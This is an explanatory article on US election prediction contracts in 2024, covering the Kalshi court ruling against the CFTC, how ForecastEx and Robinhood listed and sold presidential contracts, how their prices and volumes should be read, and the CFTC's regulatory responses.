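# US election contracts after the Kalshi ruling: ForecastEx, Robinhood and the CFTC in autumn 2024

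## The court ruling and how an exchange lists an election contract

An event contract is a derivative that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, oversees the exchanges that list such contracts. Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC licensed in 2020, offered them on hurricanes, China's economic growth and the Oscars, but no licensed US exchange offered a contract on who would win an election until autumn 2024. In September of that year, a federal judge held that the CFTC had no authority to ban Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress. An appeal court declined to suspend the ruling on 2 October, five weeks before the general election of 5 November.

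Kalshi's contract was a yes-or-no contract on whether a given party would control the House (or the Senate) in the next term. Suppose Yes on a Republican Senate trades at 60 cents. The Yes buyer puts up 60 cents and the No buyer puts up 40. If Republicans win the chamber, the Yes holder collects the full dollar, a gain of 40 cents; if they don't, the No holder collects it. Ignoring fees, Yes is worth buying at 60 cents only for someone who thinks the chance is above 60%, which is why people read the price as a probability. Under the contract terms given in the CFTC's *In the Matter of the Certification by KalshiEX LLC of Derivatives Contracts*, traders had to order in multiples of 5,000 contracts, so the smallest purchase in this example would cost $3,000.

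### From filing to trading

One ruling could open a market so quickly because an exchange can list a new contract without the CFTC's advance approval. Jia Cobb, the judge who decided Kalshi's case, traced the history of the listing procedure in *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024). From 1974 to 2000, an exchange needed approval in advance and had to show that a new contract served an economic purpose and was not against the public interest. Congress ended that default requirement in 2000. Since then, a designated contract market, which is an exchange licensed by the CFTC to list derivatives, has been able to self-certify a new contract by declaring to the agency that it is lawful, and may list it the next business day.

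The eCFR's *Listing products for trading by certification* requires the filing to include the contract's terms, the intended listing date and an analysis of why the contract complies with the law. The exchange must also post the filing on its website. Under the Federal Register's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024), if the CFTC receives the filing before 8:15 a.m. on one business day, trading can start at 8:15 a.m. on the next. The CFTC does not have to act for trading to start, and it does not consider certification to be its approval. Mersinger (2023), one of the agency's commissioners, pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Commencement of 90-Day Review* that assessing the public interest is the CFTC's job, not the exchange's.

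The agency's tool for that job is the special rule, which Congress added in 2010. Under the U.S. Code, the CFTC may ban an event contract that is contrary to the public interest if the contract involves one of these:

- activity that is unlawful under any federal or state law
- terrorism
- assassination
- war
- gaming
- a similar activity that the CFTC has named by rule

The CFTC may consider whether a contract is good for the public only if the contract involves an activity on the statute's list, and the Kalshi case depended on that condition.

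When the CFTC suspects that a contract falls on the list, it can open a 90-day review and must approve or disapprove the contract at the end. The eCFR's *Review of event contracts based upon certain excluded commodities* directs the agency to "request" that the exchange suspend trading during the review. In practice, exchanges and courts have treated the request as a bar on trading.

### Election markets before Kalshi

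Americans could already bet small amounts on elections outside the licensed exchanges. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, the appeal court's opinion on the stay, Millett (2024) described the main venues. Two were academic markets that operated under no-action letters, in which CFTC staff agree not to recommend enforcement. The Iowa Electronic Markets, at the University of Iowa, got its letter in 1993, with limits of 2,000 traders per election market and $500 per trader. PredictIt, which Victoria University of Wellington ran from New Zealand, got one in 2014, with limits of 5,000 traders and $850. Polymarket opened in 2020 without registering. In a settlement that the CFTC announced in January 2022, it agreed to pay $1.4 million and keep US customers out, though Kalshi later alleged that Americans were still trading there.

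Before Kalshi, only one licensed exchange had tried to list election contracts, the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex). The CFTC banned those contracts in April 2012 on the ground that they were gaming. *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, adds that CFTC staff also withdrew PredictIt's no-action letter in August 2022, and that PredictIt stayed open only because it won an injunction.

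### The ban of September 2023

Kalshi first sought approval for contracts on control of Congress in July 2022, with a position limit of $25,000. After most of a year of extensions and talks, it withdrew that version, and on 12 June 2023 it self-certified a new one, with changes that answered objections others had raised. It set a 5,000-contract minimum to discourage casual betting, and it raised the position limits, up to $100 million for some traders, to make the contract useful to businesses hedging real political risk. The CFTC later used the $100 million figure against Kalshi in court. Kalshi also barred more people from trading, including candidates, campaign staff, employees of large polling firms and their families.

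On 23 June the agency opened a 90-day review and asked Kalshi not to list the contracts in the meantime. It received 1,378 public comments, more than 600 of them expressing concern about election integrity, and on 22 September it banned the contracts. The CFTC said the special rule applied for two reasons. Taking a position was "gaming", because it meant staking money on a contest between other people, and it involved unlawful activity, because many states outlaw betting on elections. The agency then found the contracts contrary to the public interest. It reasoned that control of a chamber affects the economy too diffusely for a $1-or-nothing payoff to hedge any particular risk, and that people might profit from spreading misinformation or voting against their own preferences.

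Behnam (2023), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam Regarding CFTC Order*, argued that policing manipulation in an election market would turn a derivatives regulator into "an election cop". Mersinger dissented and Caroline Pham abstained. Pham (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham Regarding Political Event Contracts*, explained that the injunction protecting PredictIt might also prevent the agency from acting against Kalshi.

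### Cobb's two steps

Kalshi sued in November 2023. While the case was before Cobb, the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. So Cobb had to decide for herself what the special rule meant. She vacated the ban on 6 September 2024 and published her reasons on 12 September.

Cobb first reasoned that gaming requires a game. The Commodity Exchange Act does not define "gaming", and dictionaries define it as playing games, or playing games for stakes. The CFTC had instead equated gaming with gambling and borrowed a definition of "bet or wager" from a 2006 law on internet gambling, though neither "bet" nor "wager" appears in the Act. Cobb saw no reason to use that definition. She also noted that the agency had never reviewed Kalshi's contracts on the Oscars, which are as much a contest as an election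 is. Under her definition, contracts on the Super Bowl or a poker tournament could still count as gaming.

The second step concerned the word "involve". The CFTC argued that a contract involves a listed activity if trading it amounts to that activity. Cobb held that the word refers to the contract's underlying event. She found that the agency's reading failed for other activities on the list, because nobody can engage in war, terrorism or assassination by trading a contract. If "involve" must refer to the event for those three, it should do the same for gaming and unlawful activity. The event underlying a contract on control of the Senate is an election, which is neither a game nor a crime.

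Together, the CFTC's two readings cover far more than elections. Many states define gambling as staking money on any uncertain event, which includes buying a contract on next month's snowfall. If trading can itself be the listed activity, then the snowfall contract is gaming, and it is also unlawful activity in every state that forbids such gambling. The CFTC could then call in any event contract for a public-interest review, the system Congress abolished in 2000, and the list in the special rule would not limit which contracts it could review.

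The agency had a better answer to this than the opinion might suggest. The CFTC's *Emergency Motion for Stay Pending Appeal and Immediate Interim Relief* (2024) begins with the text of the statute. Congress used "based upon" for the event that underlies a contract and then, in the same sentence, "involve" for the listed activities, so presumably it meant something different. On state law, the agency relied on laws aimed specifically at election bets rather than on general gambling bans. About twenty states have such statutes, and courts were refusing to enforce election bets as early as 1828. A Georgia court, in a passage that the CFTC quoted in its 2023 order, wrote that they "strike at the foundations of popular institutions". The agency accepted that federal law overrides state law on a licensed exchange, so buying a Kalshi contract is not itself a crime anywhere. But it argued that a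 contract can still involve something that states forbid for reasons unconnected with futures trading. That reading would subject election contracts to review, but not contracts on snowfall.

This mostly answers the objection that every contract would come under review, at least for the "unlawful activity" category, but the argument is weaker elsewhere. Cobb could not see why a state's general ban on wagers should be ignored while its specific ban on election wagers counted, and the wording of the special rule does not make that distinction. The argument also gives "involve" one meaning for war and another for gambling. Cobb's own reading also makes "involve" somewhat broader than "based upon", since a contract on weapons sales could involve war without depending on whether a war breaks out. Overall, her reading seems better, though not by a wide margin.

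### What the appeal court decided

The CFTC asked Cobb on 12 September to suspend her ruling during an appeal, and she refused. Kalshi listed its contracts the same day. They traded for about eight hours before the appeal court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) issued an administrative stay, a short freeze that gives judges time to read the papers. The court's *Kalshiex LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024) states that the freeze should not be read as a view on the merits of the motion. The three judges heard argument on 19 September. On 2 October they lifted the freeze and denied a stay pending appeal, which would have suspended the ruling until they decided the appeal.

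A party that wants such a stay must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. Millett, who wrote for the court, called the first question "close and difficult" and did not decide it, so the court did not endorse Cobb's reading of the statute. It denied the stay only because the CFTC had not shown that a few months of election trading would probably do lasting damage.

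The CFTC's main example was an apparently fake poll, published by Delphi Analytica in July 2017, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, 30% to 26%. On PredictIt that day, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to 63 and finished at 70. Millett was unimpressed, since Kid Rock never ran, Stabenow won, and the long-run effect was almost undetectable. Those facts rebut a claim about election outcomes, but not quite the CFTC's narrower worry that someone could move a price for a few hours around a debate or a fundraising deadline, because the price did move for a few hours. However, the CFTC had no evidence that anyone faked the poll to make money on PredictIt, or that any voter or donor noticed the price.

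The CFTC's other example was a trader who placed large bets on Mitt Romney in 2012, on an unregulated exchange that has since suspended trading. David Rothschild and a colleague studied the trades and thought it "conceivable" that the trader wanted to make Romney look stronger and so help fundraising and turnout. They also found that other traders spotted the pattern easily. Millett treated the motive as speculation and added that the CFTC had offered no other evidence of such schemes in 36 years of unregulated election markets. This was a little unfair to the CFTC, which had cited heavy betting against Donald Trump on Polymarket only days earlier. The economist Rajiv Sethi described that betting as an attempt at manipulation, but it too had failed, so it would probably not have changed the result.

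The court's reasoning looks weakest on scale. A quiet record on markets that cap each trader at $500 or $850 is little evidence about a market where some traders can hold $100 million. The CFTC argued that the bigger limits multiply the reward for cheating. A larger market also costs more to manipulate, so the net effect could go either way, and in October 2024 nobody had data. Millett allowed for this by denying the stay without prejudice, which left the CFTC free to return with better evidence. She listed what might count: campaigns urging supporters to buy contracts, foreigners getting around Kalshi's restrictions, or prices that misled voters about a candidate's strength.

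She also reminded the CFTC that, under the last item on the special rule's list, it could name election contracts by rule as a "similar activity" contrary to the public interest if it believed they were dangerous. In the seven years since the Kid Rock poll, it had not done so. Mersinger had made the same complaint in 2023. Such a rule might not have worked, because the CFTC would have had to explain what elections have in common with gaming or war. The agency did not approve a final rule on these public-interest determinations until 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). By then its approach had changed. The version it proposed that June generally did not cover election outcomes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets*.

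### Exchanges that were not in the case

The ruling formally affected only Kalshi. Cobb vacated just the 2023 order, which, as Behnam had noted at the time, banned the contracts only "on or through" that exchange. But her reasoning applies to any exchange. If an election is neither a game nor a crime, the special rule does not cover contracts on the presidency, a governorship or a single Senate seat, just as it does not cover those on control of the House.

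Other exchanges still ran some risk. Cobb's opinion did not bind other judges, and the appeals court could still reverse it. The CFTC could also have opened a new 90-day review of any newcomer's contracts, and a review that began in early October could have lasted past the election. But the agency would have had to assert that an election contract may involve gaming or unlawful activity, weeks after a federal judge had rejected that claim and with no stay in force. Self-certification also let an exchange go from filing to trading in a day. ForecastEx, an exchange owned by the brokerage Interactive Brokers, listed election contracts within days of the October decision, and before the end of that month the retail broker Robinhood was offering ForecastEx's presidential contracts to its customers.

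## What ForecastEx and Robinhood sold, and how much was traded

ForecastEx certified its presidential contract on 2 October 2024, the day the appeal court refused to suspend the Kalshi ruling. The CFTC had licensed the exchange on 24 June, and it had opened on 31 July with contracts on subjects such as housing starts, atmospheric carbon dioxide and the corporate tax rate. In a late September interview, WatersTechnology's *ForecastEx, event contracts, and a new way to think about markets*, ForecastEx's chief executive David Downey said the company wanted "more serious stuff" than the Oscars. Fewer than 200 parties had placed bids on the exchange by then.

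On 3 October, Interactive Brokers (2024) announced that eleven election contracts would start trading at 5:15 that afternoon. Two covered whether Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would win the presidency, and two covered whether Democrats would win the House and the Senate. The other seven each covered whether the Republican would win the Senate race in one state: Arizona, Michigan, Montana, Nevada, Ohio, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin. A ForecastEx (2024) release the same day listed only the four national contracts, with trading to start on the morning of 4 October and state races to follow. Interactive Brokers has since dated the launch to 3 October.

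### Broker, exchange and clearing house

ForecastEx is both an exchange, which matches orders, and a clearing house, which holds the traders' money and pays the winners. It takes bids only through futures commission merchants, which are brokers registered with the CFTC to take customers' orders and money for derivatives (ForecastEx 2024). Interactive Brokers LLC, one of these brokers, belongs to the same group as ForecastEx. Another affiliate keeps bids posted on both sides of various markets so that customers have someone to trade with. The group therefore owns the exchange, a broker and a trader on the exchange, which is a conflict of interest. To limit this conflict, ForecastEx fills the affiliate's bid last when another customer has bid the same price.

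Robinhood joined on 28 October, eight days before the election. According to Robinhood's *Introducing the Presidential Election Market* (2024), its subsidiary Robinhood Derivatives, a futures commission merchant, offered two contracts, one for Harris and one for Trump, "through ForecastEx". Robinhood took the customer's order and money, while ForecastEx matched the order, held the cash and paid out. Robinhood offered the contracts to a limited number of customers at first and to everyone eligible within the week. Trading ran from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. Eastern time except on Saturdays, and Robinhood planned nearly round-the-clock hours for election week.

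Robinhood also offered fewer choices than ForecastEx, where a trader could buy Yes or No on either candidate. According to Fox Business' *Election Day outcome bets on Robinhood offer chance to profit* (2024), a Robinhood customer could own only the Yes contract, and only for one candidate. So for every contract a Robinhood customer held, someone outside Robinhood held the opposite one.

Customers had to be US citizens and apply for a derivatives account. Casten and Merkley (2024), who wrote to Robinhood in December with three other members of Congress, thought the requirements too lax because a customer needed only to have margin investing switched on or to hold one of the higher levels of options approval. Robinhood had paid a $70 million fine in 2021, partly for approving thousands of customers for options trading who did not qualify. The comparison with options is only partly fair, because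 some options positions can leave a customer owing far more than they put in, whereas a buyer of an election contract pays the full price at the start and cannot lose more. But about half of these buyers should expect to lose everything they paid, and the lawmakers worried that capped losses would encourage people to bet more often.

In Letter 24-09, dated 12 July, staff at the CFTC (2024) agreed not to recommend enforcement against ForecastEx for skipping certain reports that the agency requires for swaps, the legal category these contracts fall into. In return, ForecastEx had to hold enough cash to cover every position in full, clear all its contracts itself, and publish the time, size and price of each trade. The letter was not about elections and did not approve ForecastEx's election contracts. ForecastEx had told staff that its contracts covered "economic or commercial events", and staff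 added in a footnote that they were not deciding whether any contract complied with the special rule. The legal basis for the election contracts was self-certification and the Kalshi ruling.

### One trade from purchase to payout

In an example with made-up prices, one customer in the market on whether Trump will win bids 60 cents for Yes on 4 October, and another bids 41 cents for No. ForecastEx has only buyers, not sellers. Because the two bids add up to the $1.01 that the exchange requires, it creates one Yes contract and one No contract, together called a pair. Each buyer's contract is with ForecastEx rather than with the other buyer, and the clearing house holds the $1.01. In January it pays $1 to the buyer who was right and keeps the remaining cent, which is the exchange's only fee, according to WatersTechnology.

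If Trump wins, the Yes buyer gains 40 cents and the No buyer loses 41. If Trump loses, the No buyer gains 59 cents and the Yes buyer loses 60.

A holder who wants to leave early cannot sell, so they buy the other side instead. If the price of Yes has risen to 70 cents by late October, the original Yes holder can bid 31 cents for No, and ForecastEx pairs that bid with a new buyer's 70-cent bid for Yes. The exchange's rules bar anyone from holding both sides of one question, so the clearing house cancels the holder's Yes and No and credits them with $1. The holder has paid 91 cents in total and gained 9, one cent less than an outright sale at 70 cents would have gained, because the exchange's cent came out of their profit. ForecastEx has now taken in $2.02 over the two pairs and will pay out $2.00. The holder also needs 31 cents of spare cash to get out, since the exchange requires full payment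 even for a bid that closes a position.

In its certification of 2 October, ForecastEx (2024) defined the winner as the candidate whom Congress certifies at its joint session on 6 January. The contract resolves at 9 a.m. Chicago time on 7 January, when the Congressional Record publishes the result, and the clearing house pays at 1 p.m. ForecastEx would postpone settlement if Congress delayed the certification, if a lawsuit could still change the winner, or if no candidate reached 270 electoral votes. The networks' calls on election night do not settle the contract, so a customer who makes a winning bet in October and holds it has money tied up for two months after most people know the result.

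### The coupon, and how to read a price

To compensate for the wait, the contracts pay something close to interest. ForecastEx said in its launch release that it would distribute all the income from the cash it holds to its member brokers each month, as an "Incentive Coupon", and that it expected some of them to pass part of it on. Interactive Brokers advertised a rate of 4.33% a year to its customers at launch, on each position's daily closing value. A contract that stays at 60 cents for the 95 days from 4 October to 7 January earns

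$0.60 × 0.0433 × 95/365 ≈ $0.0068,

or about 0.7 cents. Actual prices do not stay put. If this contract trades at 60 cents until the election and at 99 cents afterwards, it earns about 1.0 cent; if it falls to 2 cents after the election, it earns about 0.2. Robinhood mentioned no coupon in its launch statement.

Both launch releases said that a price of $0.35 corresponds to a 35% probability. That is right to within about a point, but the fee and the coupon both matter at that precision. In the example, Yes at 60 and No at 41 cannot both be probabilities, because they add up to 101%. Leaving interest aside, the Yes buyer breaks even if Trump's chance is 60% and the No buyer if it is 59%, so the prices suggest a chance between the two.

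Over the full 95 days the two buyers together earn about 1.1 cents in coupons on their $1.01, slightly more than the fee. The trade still isn't free, because the coupon mainly replaces interest they could have earned in a savings product. Without the coupon, a Yes buyer who could earn 4.33% elsewhere would need the chance of Yes to be above 60.7% for the trade to be worthwhile, and a No buyer would need it to be below 58.5%. The range in which neither wants to trade would then be about two percentage points wide instead of one. For someone who bought a week before the election and sold just after it, interest hardly mattered, and the fee was the main distortion.

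The prices that Robinhood's customers saw were probably a little further off. They held only Yes contracts, on Harris or on Trump, so other traders had to take No on both. A No on Harris and a No on Trump together pay $1 whichever of them wins. If Harris is at 44 cents and Trump at 58, the two No contracts cost 57 and 43 cents, exactly $1, and a firm that buys both earns only the coupon. The two Yes prices would therefore tend to add up to about $1.02, and both would need to be scaled down slightly to be read as percentages.

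ForecastEx's prices are less reliable at the extremes because it accepts bids only from 2 to 99 cents, which makes it impossible to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance by price.

### Who could trade, how much, and until when

On 28 October, the day Robinhood launched, amended terms for the presidential contract took effect. In ForecastEx's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2024), the exchange barred the following from trading:

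- people who live outside the United States
- presidential candidates and their paid campaign staff, and candidates for any other federal or statewide office
- the sitting president, members of Congress, and the paid staff of both
- paid employees of national party organisations, political action committees and major polling organisations
- the immediate families and household members of all of these, and the organisations themselves

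Robinhood had its customers sign a statement that they were in none of these groups.

The terms set a position accountability level of 250,000 contracts in any one market, which would cost $150,000 at 60 cents each. A trader could exceed this level and keep buying until ForecastEx stepped in. ForecastEx could ask the trader to explain the position, and could order them to stop adding to it or to reduce it. If the trader refused, the clearing house could sell the position off. In *The Power of Prediction*, an Interactive Brokers podcast, Wilkinson and Torres (2024) described million-dollar orders during the presidential race, for "millions of contracts at a time". The rules allowed an order for two million contracts in one market, eight times the accountability level. The level also applied to each question separately, so a trader could hold 250,000 Yes contracts on Trump and 250,000 No contracts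 on Harris, which is nearly the same bet twice, without exceeding it. However, brokers had to report every customer's position to the clearing house daily, down to a single contract, so the exchange could at least see large holdings.

ForecastEx's *Modifications to Terms and Conditions for Election Contracts* (2024), a letter to the CFTC dated 10 October, states that from 28 October trading would continue until the end of the day two days before resolution, which for the presidential contract meant 5 January 2025. Under the original terms, trading would have stopped on 4 November, so nobody could have traded on election day or election night, and all holders would have had to keep their positions until January. The filing of 28 October appears to give both deadlines because it is a marked-up document in which the old and new wording run together. The original certification has only the pre-election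 deadline, which must therefore be the old wording.

### Counting the volume

The published totals for autumn 2024 are in different units, and they do not all cover the same contracts.

| Market | Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastEx | over 1 million | 3–7 October | election contracts |
| ForecastEx | over 500 million | 3 October to late November | contracts, mostly on elections |
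| Robinhood | over 500 million | about a week up to the election | presidential contracts, all listed on ForecastEx |
| Kalshi | $338 million | 4 October to 5 November | purchases of all its election contracts |
| Polymarket | about $3.6 billion | January to November | trading in its presidential winner market |

Both ForecastEx totals come from its parent group. Interactive Brokers (2024) announced the first million, and Jose Torres, its senior economist, gave the later figure on the podcast of 26 November. Even the first million was a large increase for an exchange that had made only 46,820 pairs in its first eight weeks.

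A contract costs from 2 to 99 cents, so 500 million contracts at an average of 50 cents would have cost $250 million. The total also depends on whether Torres counted one side of each trade or both, which he did not say. ForecastEx's rulebook treats the Yes and the No in a pair as two contracts. By that definition, 500 million contracts would be 250 million pairs, for which buyers paid about $253 million. But exchanges usually count each match once. If Torres was counting pairs, buyers on the two sides together paid about $505 million, and ForecastEx's fee of a cent per pair came to about $5 million.

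On its results call in February 2025, Robinhood (2025) told investors that customers had traded over half a billion contracts in about a week. ForecastEx listed all of them, so its own total should already include them, and adding the two figures to get a billion would probably count the same trades twice. Most of ForecastEx's election volume probably came through Robinhood. Subtracting one figure from the other does not show how much came through Interactive Brokers, because both are round minimums.

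Most of Robinhood's trading also came very late. Fox Business reported that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, announced on the evening of Sunday 3 November that customers had traded 100 million contracts. If he counted the same way for the total he gave in February, about four-fifths of the trading came after that announcement, in the last two days or so.

Most of Kalshi's trading came late in the campaign too, and the data on it are much better. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses the exchange's own records of individual trades. Purchases grew from $0.3 million on 4 October to $114 million on election day, and the last five days made up 63% of the $338 million total. The total leaves out sales, because including them would count the same trade twice. Some later articles mistakenly credit Kalshi's 2024 volume to Robinhood,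 whose election contracts that autumn were ForecastEx's.

The two licensed exchanges started with nearly equal trading. Cryptonewz (2024) reported $346,000 on ForecastEx and $344,101 on Kalshi as of 4 October, when Polymarket's presidential market had already passed $1.2 billion. By the election, Kalshi's purchases and any plausible dollar value for ForecastEx's trading were both in the hundreds of millions.

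Polymarket's $3.6 billion, which Crane and Strumpf cite, is the hardest figure to compare with the others. Polymarket settles its trades on a public blockchain, which records every filled order. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) reproduces a trade in which one person bought 210 Trump No shares from two sellers for $123.90. The records include the purchase and both sales, so adding up all the entries gives $247.80. In another trade, nobody sold shares. One person paid $3,960 for 6,000 Biden No shares, another paid $2,040 for 6,000 Biden Yes shares, and Polymarket created both sets against the combined $6,000, much as ForecastEx creates a pair. When a Yes holder and a No holder both want to sell, Polymarket can also cancel their shares and divide the money between them.

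Tsang and Yang separate these flows and build three measures from them:

- Exchange-equivalent volume is the trading in existing shares, plus whichever is smaller of the dollars spent on newly created shares and the dollars returned on cancelled ones.
- Net inflow is the dollars spent on new shares minus the dollars returned on cancelled ones.
- Gross activity is exchange-equivalent volume plus the size of the net inflow, whether money came in or went out.

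Suppose that in one month traders exchange $100 of existing shares, spend $60 on new ones and get back $20 by cancelling shares. Exchange-equivalent volume is $120, net inflow is $40 and gross activity is $160. Exchange-equivalent volume counts matching amounts of creation and cancellation as ordinary trading, because it is more or less arbitrary whether Polymarket's software fills an order with an existing share or a new one.

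For October 2024, Tsang and Yang find exchange-equivalent volume of $391 million in the Trump market and $192 million in the Harris market, with net inflows of $176 million and $106 million. These four figures add up to about $866 million. For the same month, The Defiant's *Monthly Polymarket Volume Soars To $2.28 Billion As Election Looms* (2024) gave a platform-wide total well over twice as large. Double counting may not explain all of the gap, because the platform-wide total also includes every other market on Polymarket. Still, the $3.6 billion is not directly comparable with Kalshi's $338 million. Polymarket was clearly the larger market even so. Its exchange-equivalent volume on Trump and Harris in October alone was $583 million, well above the total Kalshi's customers spent on election contracts through election day.

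## What the CFTC did about contracts it considered illegal

In the last weeks of the 2024 campaign, the CFTC was supervising a market that its chairman considered unlawful. Rostin Behnam told a Bloomberg forum on 22 October that the agency had considered contracts on political events illegal under US law for "10 to 15 years", according to Markets Media's *CFTC Chair Updates on Political Betting Markets, Crypto Regs* (2024). Election contracts had by then been trading on ForecastEx for almost three weeks, and Robinhood joined the market six days later.

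Behnam repeated his 2023 complaint that these markets would make the CFTC an "election cop". If someone alleged that a false story or a voting irregularity had moved a price, the agency might have to investigate, which he called "a bridge too far" for a market regulator. Bloomberg Law's *CFTC to Police Bet Platforms But Would Rather Not* (2024) reported that he still promised enforcement in a television interview the same day: "We'll pursue any action, as we do in any part of our markets." The CFTC supervises whatever trades on a licensed exchange, including contracts it is asking a court to let it ban.

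Caroline Pham, one of the two Republican commissioners, thought the "election cop" worry was misplaced. According to Cleary Gottlieb's summary, she argued that the CFTC oversees crop-yield futures without taking over the Department of Agriculture's work, and that the Federal Election Commission already polices campaigns. The comparison works for routine supervision but less well for investigations, because deciding whether a campaign spread a false poll is much more politically awkward than deciding whether a trader spread a false crop report. That gives the CFTC a reason to dislike the job, but it has little bearing on whether the contracts are legal.

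Five weeks earlier, on 17 September, while the appeal court's freeze was keeping Kalshi's contracts off the market, someone at a Georgetown University conference asked Behnam what the CFTC would do about the offshore platform Polymarket. He said the agency was "observing any activity that's occurring offshore and providing exposure to US customers", according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Is Scrutinizing Offshore Betting Platforms With US Traders* (2024).

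Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee (2024), had written to Behnam six days earlier that the CFTC was itself pushing customers towards such platforms by blocking Kalshi. He also accused the agency of acting without authority and demanded its documents on political contracts by 25 September. The ban probably did send some business abroad. But Polymarket remained by far the largest market after Kalshi and ForecastEx opened, so the ban cannot have been the only reason people traded there.

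### The powers it had against the new contracts

The CFTC's most direct way to stop ForecastEx would have been a 90-day review under the special rule. It has to announce any such review on its website. The agency's history of its dealings with event contracts, in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), lists its reviews of Nadex, Kalshi and ErisX, an exchange that wanted to list football contracts, but none of ForecastEx. There is no known record that the CFTC reviewed ForecastEx's election contracts or wrote to ForecastEx or Robinhood about them.

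The agency could also have asked the appeal court again for a stay, since the judges had left that open if it found better evidence of harm, but there is no known record of a second request. The CFTC filed its main appeal brief in mid-October and argued again that election contracts involve gaming and unlawful activity. Cleary Gottlieb notes that the CFTC did not address the court's doubts about the threat to elections in that brief. This made sense as a way to win the appeal, because the case depended on what the statute means, and the judges had called that question close. But the court had scheduled briefs until early December, so winning the appeal could not have stopped trading before election day.

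The CFTC would have needed even longer to name elections a "similar activity" by rule, because it must first propose a rule and take public comments. As of June 2026, it had never named any activity this way.

That left the CFTC with its powers against fraud and manipulation, which do not depend on whether a contract should exist. Behnam promised to use these powers. There is no known enforcement case from that autumn against anyone trading election contracts on ForecastEx or Kalshi.

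### The hold on Kalshi's trading rules

On 24 September 2024, the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight suspended an exchange's rule change for 90 days, until 23 December. At least one critic took this for an attack on election contracts. Lofchie (2024), in *CFTC Seeks Comment on Election Futures Contracts*, wrote that the CFTC had "effectively run out the clock" by keeping such contracts off the market until after the election, and called the staff's stated reasons "a stretch".

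The CFTC's *Notification of Stay* (2024) names the exchange as Kalshi. The rule change, which Kalshi had filed on 11 September, would have let traders ask for quotes on large orders. Kalshi (2024) explained the procedure in a comment to the agency. Suppose a trader wants 50,000 contracts in a market where few people have posted offers:

1. The trader posts a public request under a pseudonym, giving the market and the number of contracts.
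2. Other members reply with the prices at which they would buy and sell that number.
3. The trader may accept only the best price, and the member who offered it has 30 seconds to confirm.
4. After a 15-second wait, Kalshi places both orders on its ordinary order book, where orders already waiting at that price fill first.

The staff objected that members who communicate before a trade might arrange it in advance, and that the system might not be open and competitive. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also opposed the change, arguing that approval would compromise the CFTC's commitment to the public interest. Kalshi replied that every trade would go through the public order book, and that two much larger exchange groups, ICE and CME, already ran substantially identical systems. If that is accurate, the staff had little reason to call the proposal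 "novel", and Lofchie was right to find their explanation thin.

He was wrong about the hold's effect, though, because it did not stop Kalshi from listing any contract. The appeal court's freeze kept Kalshi's election contracts off the market until 2 October, and they then traded until election day with the hold still in force.

It may have made the election markets somewhat smaller. Kalshi wrote that several of the firms that post offers on its exchange were willing to do so "at scale" under the new system. But Kalshi's comment, filed eight days before the election, did not mention elections or accuse the staff of stalling.

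ForecastEx's extension of its trading deadline that October also counts against the charge. Exchanges certify such changes under the same regulation that the staff used to hold up Kalshi's filing. The extension took effect on schedule, though an agency that wanted to stall could have tried to delay it too, which might have closed ForecastEx's presidential market on the eve of the election.

### The rule it proposed in 2024

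The CFTC's broadest attempt to stop election contracts dated from before the Kalshi ruling. In May 2024 it proposed to define "gaming" as staking something of value on any of these:

- the outcome of a contest between other people
- the outcome of a game of skill or chance
- how a competitor performs
- anything else that happens, or fails to happen, in connection with a contest or game

An election was one of the proposal's examples, according to Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Efforts to Regulate Election Betting*. The proposal would also have barred exchanges from listing any contract that involved one of the named activities, without a case-by-case judgment about the public interest. The CFTC's two Republicans at the time, Pham and Summer Mersinger, dissented, but the three Democrats outnumbered them.

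Supporters of a ban worried about customers as well as elections. The CFTC argued that listing bets beside ordinary derivatives could lead inexperienced people to mistake gambling for investing. It also said that its rules were not designed to protect gamblers, who are protected by other federal and state laws. Better Markets (2024) filed a brief in the Kalshi appeal on 23 October.

Supporters could also cite a Senate floor exchange from 2010, shortly before Congress passed the special rule. Dianne Feinstein said the CFTC should be able to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. Blanche Lincoln, the rule's author, wanted the agency to block contracts that "exist predominantly to enable gambling". That would describe an election contract fairly well if most of its buyers had no business risk to hedge. The exchange is better evidence for the CFTC's reading than a dictionary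 definition. However, Lincoln's examples of gambling were the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby and the Masters golf tournament, and Congress did not write Feinstein's test into the statute.

Mersinger thought the new definition led to absurd results. According to Cleary Gottlieb, she gave the example that it would forbid a contract on whether Taylor Swift attends a Kansas City Chiefs game, but not one on whether she attends a Beyoncé concert. Mersinger also argued that Congress could easily have put elections on the list and had not. She was "baffled" that her colleagues were stretching the word "gaming" when they could ask whether elections were similar to it. Pham predicted "a vast gray area for exchanges".

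ForecastEx also opposed the proposal in a comment letter dated 8 August, eight weeks before it certified its own presidential contract. In the letter, *Event Contracts in Certain Excluded Commodities* (2024), the exchange said it was "not commenting on the merits of election contracts". It wanted clear rules on event contracts and complained that the proposed rules would be less clear than the existing ones.

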